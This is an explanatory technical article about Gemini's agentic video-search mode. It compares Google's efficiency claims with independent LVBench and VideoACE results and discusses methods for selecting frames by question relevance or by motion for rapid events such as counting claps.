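In September 2026, Google added a mode in which some Gemini models search a recorded video themselves. Developers call such a system agentic, meaning that the model chooses its own steps. According to Doshi and Lučić, the model decides which part of a video to load, at what speed, and whether to use frames, sound or the transcript. The process is a loop:

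1. The model reads the question and requests a transcript or a segment of the video.
2. An internal tool loads it. The model can ask for a higher frame rate or resolution than in its previous look.
3. The model reasons about what it received and either requests something else or answers.

In Google's example of a recorded lecture, the model reads the transcript first and then loads frames to check a slide. Using speech to find where things happen takes little computation. When Long and colleagues removed the transcript from their own search system, it scanned the whole video twice as often and cost 45% more. The clapping clip has no speech to help locate the thumb's movement.

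Google's response format records each request, so a developer can confirm that the model searched the video. But the records in the published example contain only an identifier and a signature, not the segment or frame rate. If the count is wrong, the developer would find it hard to tell whether the model never examined the relevant segment closely or examined it and miscounted.

Google says the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens, costs up to 66% less and improves accuracy by up to 7%. The largest savings and the largest accuracy gain come from different tests. Agentpedia reproduces figures from Google's chart for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which compares the mode with ordinary processing at 1 fps. On 1H-VideoQA, which asks questions about long videos, tokens per question fell from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose by one percentage point to 88.5%. On MinerVa, which tests complex reasoning, tokens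 fell by only 58%, but accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.0%. That is a gain of 5.3 percentage points, so Google's 7% is a relative improvement.

Long and colleagues tested the mode from outside Google, with Gemini 3.8 Flash on all of LVBench.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no video | 40.5 | $0.014 |
| Ordinary processing, 1 fps, at most 2,048 frames | 85.0 | $0.172 |
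| Gemini's agentic mode | 87.5 | $0.319 |
| VideoNexus, the team's own system | 88.6 | $0.140 |

The gain in accuracy roughly matches Google's account, but the cost rose by 85% instead of falling. The agentic mode loaded far fewer frames, an estimated 464 per question, but used 72,400 tokens for reasoning, which cost about $0.27 at the list price, most of the total. The frame limit also made ordinary processing cheaper than a full 1 fps pass over an hour of video, and Google may have counted tokens differently. VideoNexus's 1.1-point lead over the agentic mode could be due to chance.

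LVBench does not measure performance on rapid events. Google's announcement lists precise counting, split-second changes and resampling at a higher frame rate among the agentic mode's uses, but its developer documentation is more cautious. It recommends ordinary processing for clips under five minutes when processing speed matters, and for any video when every frame matters. Developers can set a frame rate or cut out a segment only in the ordinary mode, so those who know that an event is fast and roughly when it happens can control the sampling better there. Ten seconds at 10 fps takes 6,600 visual tokens at the default resolution, while a whole hour would take about 2.4 million, more than the model accepts.

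### Closer looks at rapid actions

The closest test on rapid events is *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as VideoNexus. It uses its own tools, so it does not measure Google's built-in mode. The benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions on 100 silent clips of sport, fighting, dance and similar action, each up to a minute long. The evidence for an answer lasts a median of 0.9 seconds. The wrong options usually begin and end like the right one but differ in between.

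Each model first answered after viewing the video once at 1 fps. In a second run, it could also request segments at up to 24 fps, enlarged regions and selected still frames, over at most three rounds. The questions in both runs stated when the action happened. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the second run with the times removed from the questions.

| Model | 1 fps (%) | With tools (%) | With tools, no times given (%) | Counting, 1 fps (%) | Counting, with tools (%) |
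|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.8 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 42.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.4 | 86.4 | 80.3 | 42.9 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.6 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 36.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 63.5 | 76.2 | 68.4 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 56.3 | 59.3 | 51.5 | 42.9 | 46.4 |

Counting improved the most, with all three Gemini models gaining 26 points or more, whereas training on motion had barely changed how well models count. There are only 84 counting questions, but gains this large are hard to explain by chance. They are good evidence that a capable model can count fast repetitions when given dense frames of the right moment.

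Removing the times lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, which is roughly how much models lose by having to find the event themselves, although the models in that run also had to report where they found their evidence, which may have affected their answers. The loss is probably larger in long videos, since searching an hour is much harder than searching a clip of under a minute.

Some details make the overall gains less certain. Gemini 4 Argon wrote the questions, which may raise its own scores. Some wrong options were based on mistakes in a description by Gemini 3.6 Flash, which could partly explain that model's low starting score and large gain. Scores of up to 80.8% at 1 fps suggest that many questions don't need dense frames, or that their wording still contains clues. The tools increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's total cost from $5.76 to $26.96.

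A companion paper, *Rethinking Video Agents* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), traces where the gains came from, using a question set with the same size, structure and scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected 61% of its wrong answers and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Qwen3.7-Flash corrected 33% and changed 21% to wrong ones, and on more than half of the question groups it stopped before receiving any closer look. Of the 152 answers that Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected, 55 were already right after the first round, before the tools had returned anything. Those corrections must have come from the longer instructions or luck rather than new frames.

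### Choosing frames by relevance to the question

Many systems choose frames by comparing them with the question. In the simplest version, an encoder such as CLIP turns each candidate frame and the question into vectors, and the software keeps the frames with the highest similarity:

score of frame i = similarity(vector of frame i, vector of question)

More elaborate systems use a model to choose which parts of a video to sample more densely. In VideoNexus, one model scans up to 1,024 frames for intervals relevant to the question and returns at most eight, each with an estimate of its relevance. Another model then inspects the chosen intervals more densely. Its instructions sensibly state that a sparse scan cannot prove that something is absent.

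Selecting frames by relevance works well when the question names something that stays in view, such as a red armchair. It can miss a brief event, partly because the selector scores only the frames it receives, so a contact that falls between those frames never gets a score. Giving the selector every native frame would solve this, but the encoder would then have to process them all, which is much of the computation that selection was meant to avoid.

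The scores may also fail to separate the right frames from their neighbours. If the question is whether the palms touch in the clapping clip, the highest scores may go to the frames with the clearest view of the hands. All 300 frames show a person clapping, and training on captions does little to distinguish touching palms from palms a centimetre apart.

Even a perfect selector would have trouble with counting. The clip has 90 frames in which the palms touch, so keeping the 64 frames most relevant to "palms touching" would leave out every gap between claps, and nobody could count the claps from those frames alone. These weaknesses may explain why relevance-based selection did not consistently beat even spacing on Moment-Video.

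One way out of the circle is to run lightweight software on every native frame and use its output to decide where to look. Motion-as-Prompt already does this by placing frames at peaks of tracked motion, and its choice doesn't depend on the question or on a sparse first look. Long and colleagues also mention a search system, GoP-Agent, that uses the motion data in compressed video. A motion detector would find most claps, but it would do less well on a camera flash, which moves nothing, or on a thumb that shifts by 12 pixels while the rest of the picture moves.
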